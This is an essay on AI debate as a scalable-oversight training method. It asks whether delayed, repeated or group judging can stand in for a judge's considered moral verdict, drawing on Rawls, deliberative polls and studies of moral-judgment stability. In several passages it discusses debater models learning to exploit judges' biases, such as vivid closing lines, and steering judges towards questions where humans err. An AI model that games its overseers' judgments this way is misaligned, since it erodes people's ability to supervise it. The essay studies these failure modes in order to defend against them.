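# Delayed, repeated and group judging as stand-ins for a considered moral verdict

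## Why a judge's first verdict on a moral debate may be the wrong thing to reward

AI debate is a method for training language models on questions that people find hard to judge unaided. Two models, usually copies of the same one, argue for different answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The verdict determines the training reward, with the winner gaining what the loser loses, so over many debates training pushes both models towards whatever wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the method. It addresses what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of how people can keep giving useful feedback to AI systems whose work they can no longer check themselves.

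In the simplest kind of feedback, a person marks one answer good or bad. That fails when a plausible answer has a flaw the person cannot see. Debate adds a second model and rewards the winner, so the second model has an incentive to point out the flaw and the first has an incentive to show that the flaw is not real. In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case the best way to win is to be honest. To reduce the human time needed, Irving and colleagues also suggested training another model to predict the judges' verdicts and score most of the debates.

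In 2018 no model could hold such a debate in ordinary language. Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, said in a talk that year that her team used people as the debaters instead. Models can now do this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models through debate, with a weaker model as the judge.

### A kidney and no answer key

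Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate whether a donated kidney should go to a woman of 31 who joined the waiting list last year or a man of 58 who has waited six years. (*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) uses allocation problems to compare the moral choices of models with those of people.) Alice argues that the woman is likely to live decades longer with the kidney, so giving it to her does more good. Bob answers that a waiting list is a kind of promise, and that passing over someone who has waited six years breaks it. Alice replies that the list exists to share out organs well, and that an early place on it can be a matter of luck. Bob closes by saying only that the man has watched six Christmases go by from a dialysis chair. The judge votes for Bob, and training makes both models a little more likely to argue as he did.

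Nobody can look up whether a judge chose well in a moral debate, as they could if the question were factual. Researchers who test debate on factual questions keep the right answer in reserve so they can check the judge's verdict against it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave debaters pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, one true and one false, so that the researchers could score every judge. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems, keeping the reference answers out of the debate training and using them only to check whether the debaters were fooling the judge.

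There is no reference answer for the kidney case. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, explain that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since anyone who had such a source would train a model on it directly. But without one, there is no way to measure whether a debate reached the right answer. They advise starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and working up to value-laden ones. Asked after her talk who evaluates the judges, Askell similarly suggested identifying good judges beforehand, using questions with verifiable answers. This helps with the kidney case only if skill at judging facts carries over to judging what a hospital owes a patient, and Irving and Askell list whether judging ability transfers between domains as an open question.

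Some errors in a judge's verdict can be caught without knowing the right verdict. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of two résumés that are identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's race. We can tell that the name should make no difference without knowing how good the résumé is. An experimenter could likewise swap the patients' names or ethnic backgrounds in the kidney case and see whether the verdict changes. But this check is only partial, because a judge who always favours the younger patient would pass it, and so would one who always favours the patient who has waited longer.

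One response is to exclude moral questions from debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) give a structured argument that a system trained by debate could be safe, but they restrict it to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. The doubt behind that restriction dates back to the proposal of debate itself. Irving and colleagues granted that a person could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in a photograph and still be sceptical about complex moral questions, where people may not let anyone argue them out of a wrong first sentiment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether debate's assumption that honesty wins holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) still treats the need for a ground truth as undermining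 debate in contested domains.

Keeping moral questions out of debate permanently looks difficult. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgements and trade-offs among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, because such tasks have no answer key. Researchers already run moral debates between models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) took most of its 300 questions from collections of moral scenarios, and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

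### What else could have decided the vote

Bob spoke last. With one more turn, Alice might have answered his point about the six Christmases by mentioning the younger patient's two small children, and she might have won the vote. Irving and colleagues noted that taking turns could favour one side, and suggested having both debaters write at the same time or running each debate twice with the order reversed. Carro and colleagues have their debaters write each round simultaneously, citing earlier evidence of a bias towards the second speaker. They also swap the order in which the arguments appear.

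The sentence about the Christmases may also have swayed the judge, even though it added only a picture and no information, since the judge already knew that the man had waited six years. Under the rules of the game, showing that one of an opponent's points is misleading should be enough to win. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would not follow this rule. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker one, and Alice exposes the weaker one, the judge may still believe Bob. The judge's mood could matter too. Someone who has spent the morning arguing with a hospital's billing office may have no patience for queues and rules, but on another day may think a queue is the only fair option. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short summary of the Irving and Askell paper, mentions that people's ratings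 of how wrong an act is can change depending on whether the word "morally" is present.

Some of these accidents do more damage in training than others. The bad morning will sometimes help Alice and sometimes Bob, and according to the version of the safety case that UK AISI (the AI Security Institute, a British government body) posted online, random errors of that sort should cancel out over many debates. A steady weakness for closing images will not cancel out, because any debater that ends on one wins more often, and training then makes such endings more common. This can happen without the model intending to mislead. As Irving and Askell point out, a system trained on human verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from what judges call the best answer. The held-back answers would expose the drift on a factual question, but on the kidney question researchers would see only debates that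 judges found more and more convincing.

### What the judge would say on reflection

To decide what training should reward instead, Irving and Askell roughly define human values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with allowance for differences between groups. They include the correction because they do not expect people's direct answers to be reliably right, and they give four reasons.

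People have cognitive and ethical biases, and a quick answer mostly reflects fast, heuristic thinking, when slow deliberation should also play a part. People also lack knowledge. The judge in the kidney case may not know how long a transplant lasts or what six years of dialysis does to a body. Some questions require more computation than a person can manage. A rule for one kidney also applies to every later kidney, and no one can work out in their head how it would affect thousands of patients. Finally, the right answer may depend on the community. Jumping the waiting list may be wrong in a community that has long treated the list as binding, even if it would not be wrong elsewhere.

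In all four cases, they argue, the idea of a right answer still makes sense. The answer to aim for is the one the judge would give if somebody pointed out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them, she had all the knowledge in the world, and she could think for as long as she liked. Philosophers call this end state "reflective equilibrium", in which a person's principles and her judgments about cases no longer conflict.

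No one can think for that long. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving presents debate as a way to approximate that reflection in less time. In his account, all the arguments about the kidney form an enormous tree, and two strong debaters, each steering towards the other's weakest point, trace the one path through it that matters most. But the debate still ends in a vote, which an ordinary person casts under normal conditions.

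Irving and Askell acknowledge that their target, reflective equilibrium, may not be well defined for real people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden's objection to picturing a human being as a perfectly rational creature trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They also expect disagreement to persist after reflection. Two judges could think about the kidney for years and still disagree, one giving more weight to years of life and the other to the promise.

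A more modest target, the considered verdict, avoids some of these problems. It is the verdict a particular judge would endorse after reflecting under good conditions, meaning that she is rested, informed, and acquainted with the best case for each patient. Her immediate verdict is the one she gives right after first reading the debate. Nobody observes a considered verdict directly, so rewarding it requires a proxy, which is a procedure whose observable result stands in for it.

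### Four stand-ins and their price

The first proxy is delay. The judge reads the kidney debate, waits ten minutes, a day or a week, and then votes, and only this delayed verdict counts. The wait should weaken the influence of a vivid last line and give her time for slower thinking. It takes little of her working time beyond a second reading, but the reward arrives late.

With repetition, the judge meets the same debate several times, ideally on different days and with the speakers in a different order, and the majority of her verdicts decides. This should cancel the accidents of a single sitting, such as mood. Three readings cost three times as much as one. (Machine judges make it cheap: Kenton and colleagues draw eight verdicts from their judge model on each debate and use the average as the reward.)

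In group deliberation, several judges read the debate, discuss it and then vote, either privately or in front of each other. One judge may supply a fact another lacked, or point out that "six Christmases" just means six years. The 2018 proposal included a majority vote without discussion among its remedies for biased judges, and Irving and Askell thought that discussion might be stronger. Five judges who talk for half an hour use two and a half hours of human time, plus reading time.

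A rebuttal round changes the debate but not the judging process. Each debater gets another turn to answer the other's arguments before the vote, which should weaken any claim that won only because nobody had replied to it. This adds a few minutes of reading per debate. One debater still has the last word unless both write at once, and more turns may not settle anything. Irving and colleagues proposed asking the judge for her opinion at several points in the debate, and concluding that the method is not working if each new statement still changes her mind at the end.

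Slow verdicts take a lot of time to collect at scale. Askell said in 2018 that teaching values with the techniques of the time might take millions, even tens of millions, of short human interactions. A million verdicts at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or more than eighty years of full-time work for one person, and asking for each verdict three times would take about two hundred and fifty years. Training a model to predict the slow verdicts might reduce that time, but enough of them would have to be collected first. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda leaves open whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts, given that they then produce less training data. It also lists discussion before rating among its open questions.

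A changed verdict is not always a better one, which makes the cost of collecting it harder to accept. Suppose a judge votes for Bob on Monday and for Alice a week later. Perhaps she thought it over and realized that she had learned nothing new from the Christmases. But she may equally have been tired after a long session and chosen the answer that took less thought. She may have forgotten Bob's argument about the promise and remembered only the two ages. If she discussed the case in between, she may have found that her colleagues all favoured the younger patient and not wanted to hold out alone. Or she may have been nearly undecided from the start, so that her vote varies randomly from day to day. A training system that counts the second vote will reward Alice in every one of these cases.

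## What would show that a later verdict reflects better thinking

A judge who votes for Bob on Monday and for Alice a week later has improved only if the second vote is closer to her considered verdict, which nobody can observe. But philosophers have tried to describe the conditions under which people judge well, and political scientists have needed a definition of a considered verdict to study how discussion affects opinions.

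### Rawls's considered judgments

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls calls a judgment "considered" if a person makes it in conditions that favour the sense of justice, where the usual excuses for a mistake do not apply. The person has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Rawls sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. For example, a judge who is still upset after a quarrel with a hospital's billing office would not be making a considered judgment in the kidney debate.

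Twenty years earlier Rawls had set a stricter standard. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) lists seven conditions, and a lab could meet several of them just by running its debates well. The judge must be safe from the consequences of her verdict, have nothing to gain from it, and feel certain of it. Somebody must have looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to put their side. Other conditions fit AI debate badly. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases, which rules out a case about two invented kidney patients, and he preferred cases that are not especially difficult and come up in ordinary life, because people have had a chance to reflect on them. He also excluded verdicts reached by consciously applying an ethical principle. He wanted to test principles against verdicts, which would be circular if the principles had produced the verdicts,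 so a lab that only wants good verdicts has no reason to copy this rule.

The remaining condition is stability, which requires that competent judges have reached the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. Their verdicts don't count as considered if they change from one day to the next, or if a third of the judges favour each side and the rest cannot decide. Rawls thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment when competent people disagree about it. By that standard, there may be no considered judgment about the kidney case.

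In the same paper he defined competence by a person's traits, such as ordinary intelligence, knowledge of the facts, openness to reasons and the ability to imagine what each party has at stake. He left the person's conclusions out of the definition because including them would also be circular. Researchers who compare proxies could easily make this mistake. If they favour the younger patient, and prefer a week's delay because it produces more votes for her, they haven't learned whether the delay improved anyone's thinking.

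For Rawls, reflection starts from considered judgments. A person then adjusts these judgments and her principles to each other until she reaches reflective equilibrium. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue against filtering judgments at the start and would reserve the word "considered" for those that result from the process. The considered verdict used as a training target is likewise an end product. Their argument also counts against keeping only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. Filtering by confidence would remove the judgments that might have led him to change his mind on reflection.

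### Full-consideration attitudes

Political scientists defined a similar target while studying deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues define a person's full-consideration attitude as the one she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. They take this to be the attitude that best fits her values and interests. They accept that nobody ever knows it, and use it only as a point of reference.

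Their definition lets us say what would count as improvement. They place attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and define an attitude's appropriateness as 1 minus its distance from the full-consideration attitude. Let 0 mean that the kidney should certainly go to the man, and 1 that it should certainly go to the woman. Suppose the judge would settle at 0.7 after full consideration. If she starts at 0.3, the appropriateness of her attitude is 0.6. A discussion that moves her to 0.6 raises it to 0.9, but one that moves her to 1 raises it only to 0.7, because she has overshot. Luskin and colleagues add that an attitude which was already close may become better grounded without moving. The number of changed verdicts is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking a procedure has produced.

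They also had to infer what caused people's views to change without knowing which views people ought to have reached. They distinguish weighing the merits, in which people consider arguments and evidence with an open mind, from social dynamics, in which people seek approval and avoid disagreement. If social dynamics dominate, groups should usually converge, become more extreme, and drift towards the views of their better-off members. Weighing the merits gives no obvious reason to expect these patterns. Across 21 deliberative polls they found little sign of them, and concluded that most of the change came from weighing the merits. They recognise that this inference is indirect. Careful thought could also make a group converge if one-sided news had pushed its members apart before they met.

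Philosophers have long disputed whether ideal reflection gives its results any authority. Critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that a coherent set of beliefs may still be fiction, and that someone could calmly and confidently hold that morality requires occasional random killing. Defenders reply that such a view is very unlikely to survive a search through all the relevant arguments, and that the method can justify beliefs without guaranteeing that they are true. Training on considered verdicts does not require settling this dispute, because a considered verdict is a fact about what a particular person would endorse. She might have one even if there were no moral truths, and it might be wrong if there are. Since the verdict depends on the person, a lab that rewards it still has to choose its judges.

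### What a single verdict is made of

A simple model helps to show why the two votes in the kidney case are so hard to interpret. Let a judge's lean be a number, positive if she favours the woman and negative if she favours the man, and let her vote follow the sign:

lean = considered verdict + fading reaction + lasting bias + social pressure + fatigue + random noise

Suppose one judge's considered verdict is +2, for the woman. Bob's line about the six Christmases adds a reaction of −4 that halves every day. On Monday her lean is −2 and she votes for Bob. By the following Monday the reaction has almost gone, so her lean is close to +2 and she votes for Alice. A second judge has a considered verdict of −2, for the man, and also votes for Bob on Monday. A week later she rereads the debate at the end of a long session. Fatigue draws her to the simpler thought that a younger patient gains more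 years, which shifts her lean by three points to +1, and she votes for Alice. Both judges switched from Bob to Alice, but only the first moved towards her considered verdict.

The components may interact. For example, a tired judge may react more strongly to a vivid image. But the model is good enough for working out what each proxy could change.

Delay gives a short-lived reaction time to fade, but it doesn't change a lasting bias unless the judge uses the time to notice it. It can remove fatigue if she comes back rested, or add to it if she does the second reading at the end of a shift. Forgetting the arguments makes her verdict noisier if she forgets both sides' equally, and biased if she forgets one side's faster. Rereading the debate before she votes would help her memory, but she would also reread the part about the Christmases, and some of her reaction may return.

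Averaging three independent judgments reduces noise, cutting the variance to a third of that of a single judgment, but it does not reduce a bias that is present every time. Repeated judging can be tedious, and a judge who remembers her last answer may give it again to be consistent, in which case the judgments are no longer independent. Repetition also adds no new arguments. Rawls distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, which only smooths out irregularities in what a person already thinks, from wide reflective equilibrium, in which she faces every plausible alternative and the arguments for it. He thought that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind, but asking the same question three times can produce only the narrow kind.

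Group deliberation can supply those missing arguments and expose a bias that only one judge has. A bias they all share will probably survive, and discussion may make the judges more confident in the biased verdict. Unlike delayed or repeated judging, discussion also adds social pressure by design.

A rebuttal round also reduces the fading reaction, but it does not reduce noise or most lasting biases. It makes the debate longer, and so more tiring, and gives each debater another chance to produce a memorable line.

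### Agreeing with oneself 86% of the time

Response stability, meaning how often a person gives the same answer when asked again, is the easiest of these quantities to measure, but it is a measure of quality only under strong assumptions.

Suppose that a judge sees many moral cases twice, with two options in each, and her answers agree 86% of the time. Assume that every case has a considered verdict, that she has the same chance *p* of matching it each time, and that her errors are independent. Her answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

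*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.86

This gives a *p* of about 0.92. If she answers each case three times and we take the majority answer, the chance of a match is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or about 98%. On these assumptions, three quick readings would substitute very well for reflection.

But the equation has a second solution, at about 0.08. A judge who is wrong 92% of the time agrees with herself exactly as often as one who is right 92% of the time, and taking a majority of three makes her worse. Dropping the assumption that all cases are alike gives still other results. Every judge in this table has the same 86% response stability:

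| Where the judge's errors come from | One answer is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, equally likely in every case | 92% | 98% |
| Pure guessing in 28% of cases, no errors in the rest | 86% | 86% |
| A lasting bias that always gives the wrong answer in 10% of cases, independent slips in the rest | 82% | 88% |
| A bias in every case, which only a slip ever corrects | 8% | 2% |

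No number of repetitions could raise the accuracy of the judge in the third row above 90%. In the extreme case, a judge who always follows his bias agrees with himself every time and is always wrong.

It is even harder to assume that verdicts are independent when the judge is a model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people doing the same work. Eight verdicts drawn from one judge model, as in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, will average out the randomness of sampling but not any biases the model has learned.

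So stability is not sufficient, and whether it is necessary depends on what the judge has encountered between the two answers. A judge who changes her mind for a good reason lowers her own response stability, and a procedure that never lowered it would not be producing much reflection. Rawls wrote that even a reflective equilibrium, the end point of reflection, is "not necessarily stable", because a new case or a closer look at one's assumptions can upset it. We should therefore ask for stability only when nothing relevant has changed. A night's sleep or a reworded question should not flip a considered verdict, but a good new argument might. Even this is too much to ask where the judge would regard the two options as nearly equal after full reflection, since slight noise can tip her vote and little is lost whichever way it goes.

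### Five tracking tests

Researchers have to look at the pattern of changes over many judges and debates, because whether a single verdict changes is not informative by itself. A tracking test is a check that separates reflection from the other explanations. Five such tests seem practical.

**The change follows the quality of the arguments.** Researchers could plant a flaw in one randomly chosen side of each moral debate, such as a false figure for how long a transplanted kidney lasts, or a conclusion that does not follow. They could run this test without knowing who should get the kidney, as long as they knew the flaw made the argument worse. If judges are thinking, the flaw should reduce support for that side at least as much in their later verdicts as in their immediate ones. If its effect shrinks over time, forgetting or fatigue more likely explains the change. A related approach is to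 measure learning. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell asked how much the changes of view at the first deliberative poll depended on information gained and how much on the influence of the small groups.

**Irrelevant factors lose influence.** Half the judges read Alice last and half read Bob last. Suppose Alice wins 60% of the immediate votes when she is read last and 40% when Bob is, a gap of 20 points. Reflection should narrow that gap. If it stays the same, order affects the later verdicts as much as the immediate ones. The same design can test the effect of the question's wording. Even experts find this standard hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which professional philosophers were susceptible to order and framing effects, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced them.

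A later verdict would point to reflection if the order of speakers mattered less than before while the planted flaw mattered as much, or more. A narrower gap between the two orders is not enough, because forgetting can also cause it. If half the judges have forgotten the debate by the following week and vote at random, the woman gets 55% with one order and 45% with the other. The gap has halved although nobody has thought any further, but the effect of the flaw has halved too.

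**The change survives in private.** After a discussion, each judge votes again alone and anonymously, preferably some days later. If she returns to her original view, her public vote was probably a concession to the group. If she keeps the new view, that is only limited evidence of better thinking, since people can sincerely come to believe something because everyone around them seems to believe it. A stricter test would give some judges the other members' arguments without their votes, and give other judges only the vote count. If the count alone moves judges as far as the arguments do, the discussion mostly produces conformity. Some of that conformity could still be sensible, because a judge has reason to take seriously the votes of colleagues she knows are well informed. But the votes would no longer be independent, so a fifth judge's agreement with four others would add little evidence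 that they are right.

**The change carries over to related cases.** Suppose the judge switched to Alice because she realised that the Christmases had told her nothing new. A similar image should then sway her less in a case about a place in a nursing home. If she switched because she came to doubt that waiting creates a claim, she should give waiting less weight when the scarce item is a liver. A switch that affects only the original question looks like noise, or like an effect of how she remembered that one debate. Political scientists call this kind of consistency attitude constraint. *A different take on the deliberative poll* describes it as how consistent the attitudes within one person's belief system are, and criticises research on deliberative polls for paying it little attention. The same article attributes constraint to social and psychological causes as well as logical ones, so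 a judge could become more consistent by adopting the whole outlook of her group. It would be best to ask about the related cases without reminding her of the first one, so that she doesn't answer just to look consistent.

**The change persists when the judge is rested.** Researchers assign cases at random to the start or end of a session and ask about some of them again on another morning. If the votes for Alice cluster late in the day and disappear after a night's sleep, fatigue produced them. Random assignment matters because a lab that always asks the delayed questions last can't tell whether a week of reflection or tiredness at the end of the session changed the verdict.

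All five checks can miss a constant bias, as can swapping the patients' names. A judge may give youth more weight than she would endorse on reflection, yet still notice planted flaws and ignore the order of the speakers. Her preference will hold in private and when she is rested, and it will reliably carry over to cases about livers and nursing homes. If the researchers suspect the bias, they can vary the patients' ages and ask her whether she stands by the pattern. They won't do that for a bias nobody has thought of, and UK AISI concedes the same about its proposal to check judges against known biases in domains where nobody can verify the answers.

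### Can there be a yardstick at all?

The tests assume that reflection would lead a judge to a single verdict. Rawls asked whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether it is unique and whether anyone can reach it. He declined to speculate, but allowed that the starting point or the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up. If either does, a judge who thinks first about promises may settle permanently on the man, even though she would have settled on the woman if she had thought first about years of life. Since both verdicts would result from reflection, she would have either two considered verdicts or none.

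Philosophers can accept path dependence more easily than engineers, whose training systems have to reward somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects replies arguing that reflection can make a belief better justified even if another path would have justified a different one, and that when two people diverge, it is worth finding the step at which they did. Researchers can at least partly measure path dependence by randomising which argument judges meet first and checking whether the difference in their verdicts persists after a day, a week and a month. If it fades, the procedure is converging, at least for these judges and over this period. If it persists, it is sensible to treat the case as having no single considered verdict and to give neither debater much reward for winning it.

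A more troubling possibility is that reflection does converge, but very slowly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, has argued that people use philosophical reasoning to cope with unfamiliar questions, and that it takes them a long time. People often find flaws years later in arguments that looked sound at first, and on that timescale the difference between ten minutes and a week is tiny.

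A proxy does not have to reach the end of reflection, only to come closer to it than the immediate verdict does. But more reflection can also move a judge further away. A judge who spends a week on the kidney case may find a tidy argument for always maximising years of life, adopt it, and need another year to find out what is wrong with it. At the end of the week she would be further from her considered verdict than when she started. The assumption that a later verdict is closer is most plausible for familiar kinds of case, where the likely errors are being swayed by a vivid last line or missing a fact, and a week is long enough to correct them. It is least plausible for questions that nobody has faced before, such as what people owe to a new kind of mind.

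Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a form of debate that tolerates some bad judging. He assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, though nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may overrule the human answers on up to that fraction of questions, so his opponent Alice wins only if her case would hold up wherever the errors fall. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. In a comment on the post, Dai asked how any experiment could verify this one, since many of the questions have no source of true answers to compare the judges with.

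Irving replied that spending more will sometimes produce more accurate answers, for example from teams with more expertise and time. Comparing ordinary verdicts with the more expensive ones gives "some purchase" on ε. His fallback was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing".

How much a comparison with slow verdicts reveals about errors in quick ones depends on how often the slow ones are wrong. Suppose that quick and slow verdicts on two-option cases disagree 15% of the time. If the slow verdicts are always right, the quick ones are wrong 15% of the time. If the slow verdicts are wrong in 5% of cases, the error rate of the quick ones is between 10% and 20%. If they are wrong in 10% of cases, the range widens to between 5% and 25%. The error rate is at the top of each range when quick judges make all the mistakes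 that slow judges make, as a shared lasting bias would cause. The comparison detects only the errors that time and resources correct, so it misses these shared mistakes.

Extra resources do not always correct errors, either. In the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias*, people who did online research to check an AI system's answers became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. A team that spends a week on the kidney case could likewise become more confident in a mistaken initial verdict by looking up survival statistics that support it. So the slow procedure has to pass the tracking tests itself before anyone uses it to grade a fast one.

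Irving points out that a low error rate on the questions people normally meet guarantees little, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions on which people do badly. In the kidney case, judges might be reliable on a hundred ordinary allocation cases and still be helpless against the particular closing images the models learned to use in training. Researchers would therefore have to collect slow verdicts, though they are expensive, on debates between the models in training, and collect new ones as those models change.

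## Asking the same moral question again: surveys and repeat experiments

People often change their answer to a moral question without being told anything new. Researchers need to know how often this happens anyway before they conclude that a week's delay or a discussion changed judges' minds. Psychologists have measured it by asking the same people the same moral questions several times. Political scientists had long done the same with policy questions, and they disagreed about what the changes meant.

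### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all British, six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that directs poisonous gas away from five workers and towards a sixth. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient during routine surgery and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again, with the characters' names changed so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

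The correlation between the first and second ratings averaged 0.66. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that they were no help.) About half the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the person crossed the midpoint, for example from saying that the visitor should push the switch to saying that she should not. So the earlier example of a judge who agrees with herself 86% of the time is realistic. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Only about three-quarters stayed on the same side of the midpoint or exactly on it.

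People's answers were steadier on the surgeon dilemma, where only 8% crossed the midpoint, than on the gas dilemma, where 20% did. Just over half of the sample crossed on at least one dilemma, and most of those crossed on only one or two, so the crossings did not come from a few careless participants.

Perhaps these people had thought about the cases during the week and found a reason to change their minds. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of them back for a third round, expecting that a change made for a reason would usually last. But people who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it between the second and third as people who had not. This is weaker evidence against reasoned change than it looks, because someone torn over a dilemma will cross more often than someone who is not, whatever the cause.

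*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a thesis on the same data, gives a more informative figure. The more a rating rose in one week, the more it tended to fall in the other, with a regression slope of −0.39. The slope would be 0 if every change were lasting and independent of the others. It would be −0.5 if people had fixed views and every change were noise, because a stray answer in the middle round produces a change in one week and the opposite change in the other. With a mixture of the two, the slope is minus half the share of the variation that comes from noise. By this rough estimate, noise accounts for nearly four-fifths of the week-to-week variation.

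Participants' own accounts also suggest that reasons explain little of the change in their answers. About 16% said they had changed their mind on some dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for only 19% of the crossings between the first two rounds. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that neither result is decisive, because people are often wrong about why they changed their answers, and someone could change for a good reason one week and a better one the next.

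Answers to plainer moral questions are about as unstable as answers to the dilemmas, so the dilemmas' strangeness is probably not the main cause. Rehren analysed a panel in which 127 people had rated general moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Over two and a half years, between 13% and 20% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, depending on the kind of statement. If moral views drifted steadily, far more ratings should have crossed in that time than in the week between answers to the dilemmas. The comparison is loose because the questions and the people differed, but it suggests that much of the instability appears within a few days.

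Some of the variation in people's moral answers appears within half an hour. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, had psychology students fill in a moral questionnaire six times in a single sitting, using a slider so that they could not repeat a remembered number. The answers kept varying slightly, and related answers varied together. In a given round a student might move up a little on several questions about harm and fairness, or on several about loyalty, authority and purity. The evidence for this grouping is modest, since it rests on 66 students and a small difference in how well two statistical models fit. If the pattern holds up, a passing mood shifts related answers together, and averaging a judge's answers to three similar questions asked in one afternoon will not remove its effect.

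People's opinions are more stable on topics about which they already have moral convictions. Luttrell and Togans (2020) ran five studies of attitudes to 19 topics, with gaps of two days to two months. In one, students gave their opinion of alcohol and said how far it reflected their core moral beliefs. A one-point difference in the original opinion predicted a difference of 0.83 points in the opinion two months later among those who saw the matter as strongly moral, and 0.67 among those who did not. But students have had years to form an opinion of alcohol, while a debate judge has usually never seen her case before. Stability can also be a bad sign in a judge, because a judge who cannot be persuaded will be stable however good the debaters are. Luttrell and Togans cite earlier work in which people with moralised attitudes resisted both group pressure and persuasive arguments.

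### Kidney patients, up to twenty times each

Two studies of kidney allocation resemble a choice between two debaters, each arguing for a different option, more closely than rating an act on a scale does. One of them, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), showed people pairs of invented patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Its main study ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The analysis covered the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

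In three of the repeated pairs, almost everyone chose the same patient, and individuals gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. People were divided on the other three pairs, and individuals gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly relatives to look after. The second would gain 20 years and had one such relative, but had waited two years longer and could work more hours after the operation. People chose the first patient about 63% of the time.

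That figure overstates how often two answers agree. Someone who picks the first patient in 17 showings out of 20 gives her usual answer 85% of the time, but two of her answers chosen at random will match only about 73% of the time. Allowing for how much people differed, two answers from the same person to one of the divisive pairs would have differed roughly one time in five, so response stability on a hard kidney case is probably nearer 80% than 86%.

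Accidental clicks cannot explain much of this. After each choice, a window named the chosen patient and offered a chance to go back, which people took in under 2% of trials. Close calls explain more. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each detail, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. The closer two patients' scores were, the less stable her choice between them. She may have been indifferent, in which case choosing one patient today and the other tomorrow is not inconsistent. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients.

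In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each patient description now had eight details, including life years gained, child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their answers were most consistent when seven details favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less so when the details were more mixed. More than a thousand people with valid answers had started the study, so those who stayed may have been more conscientious than average, and a less committed group might have changed their answers more.

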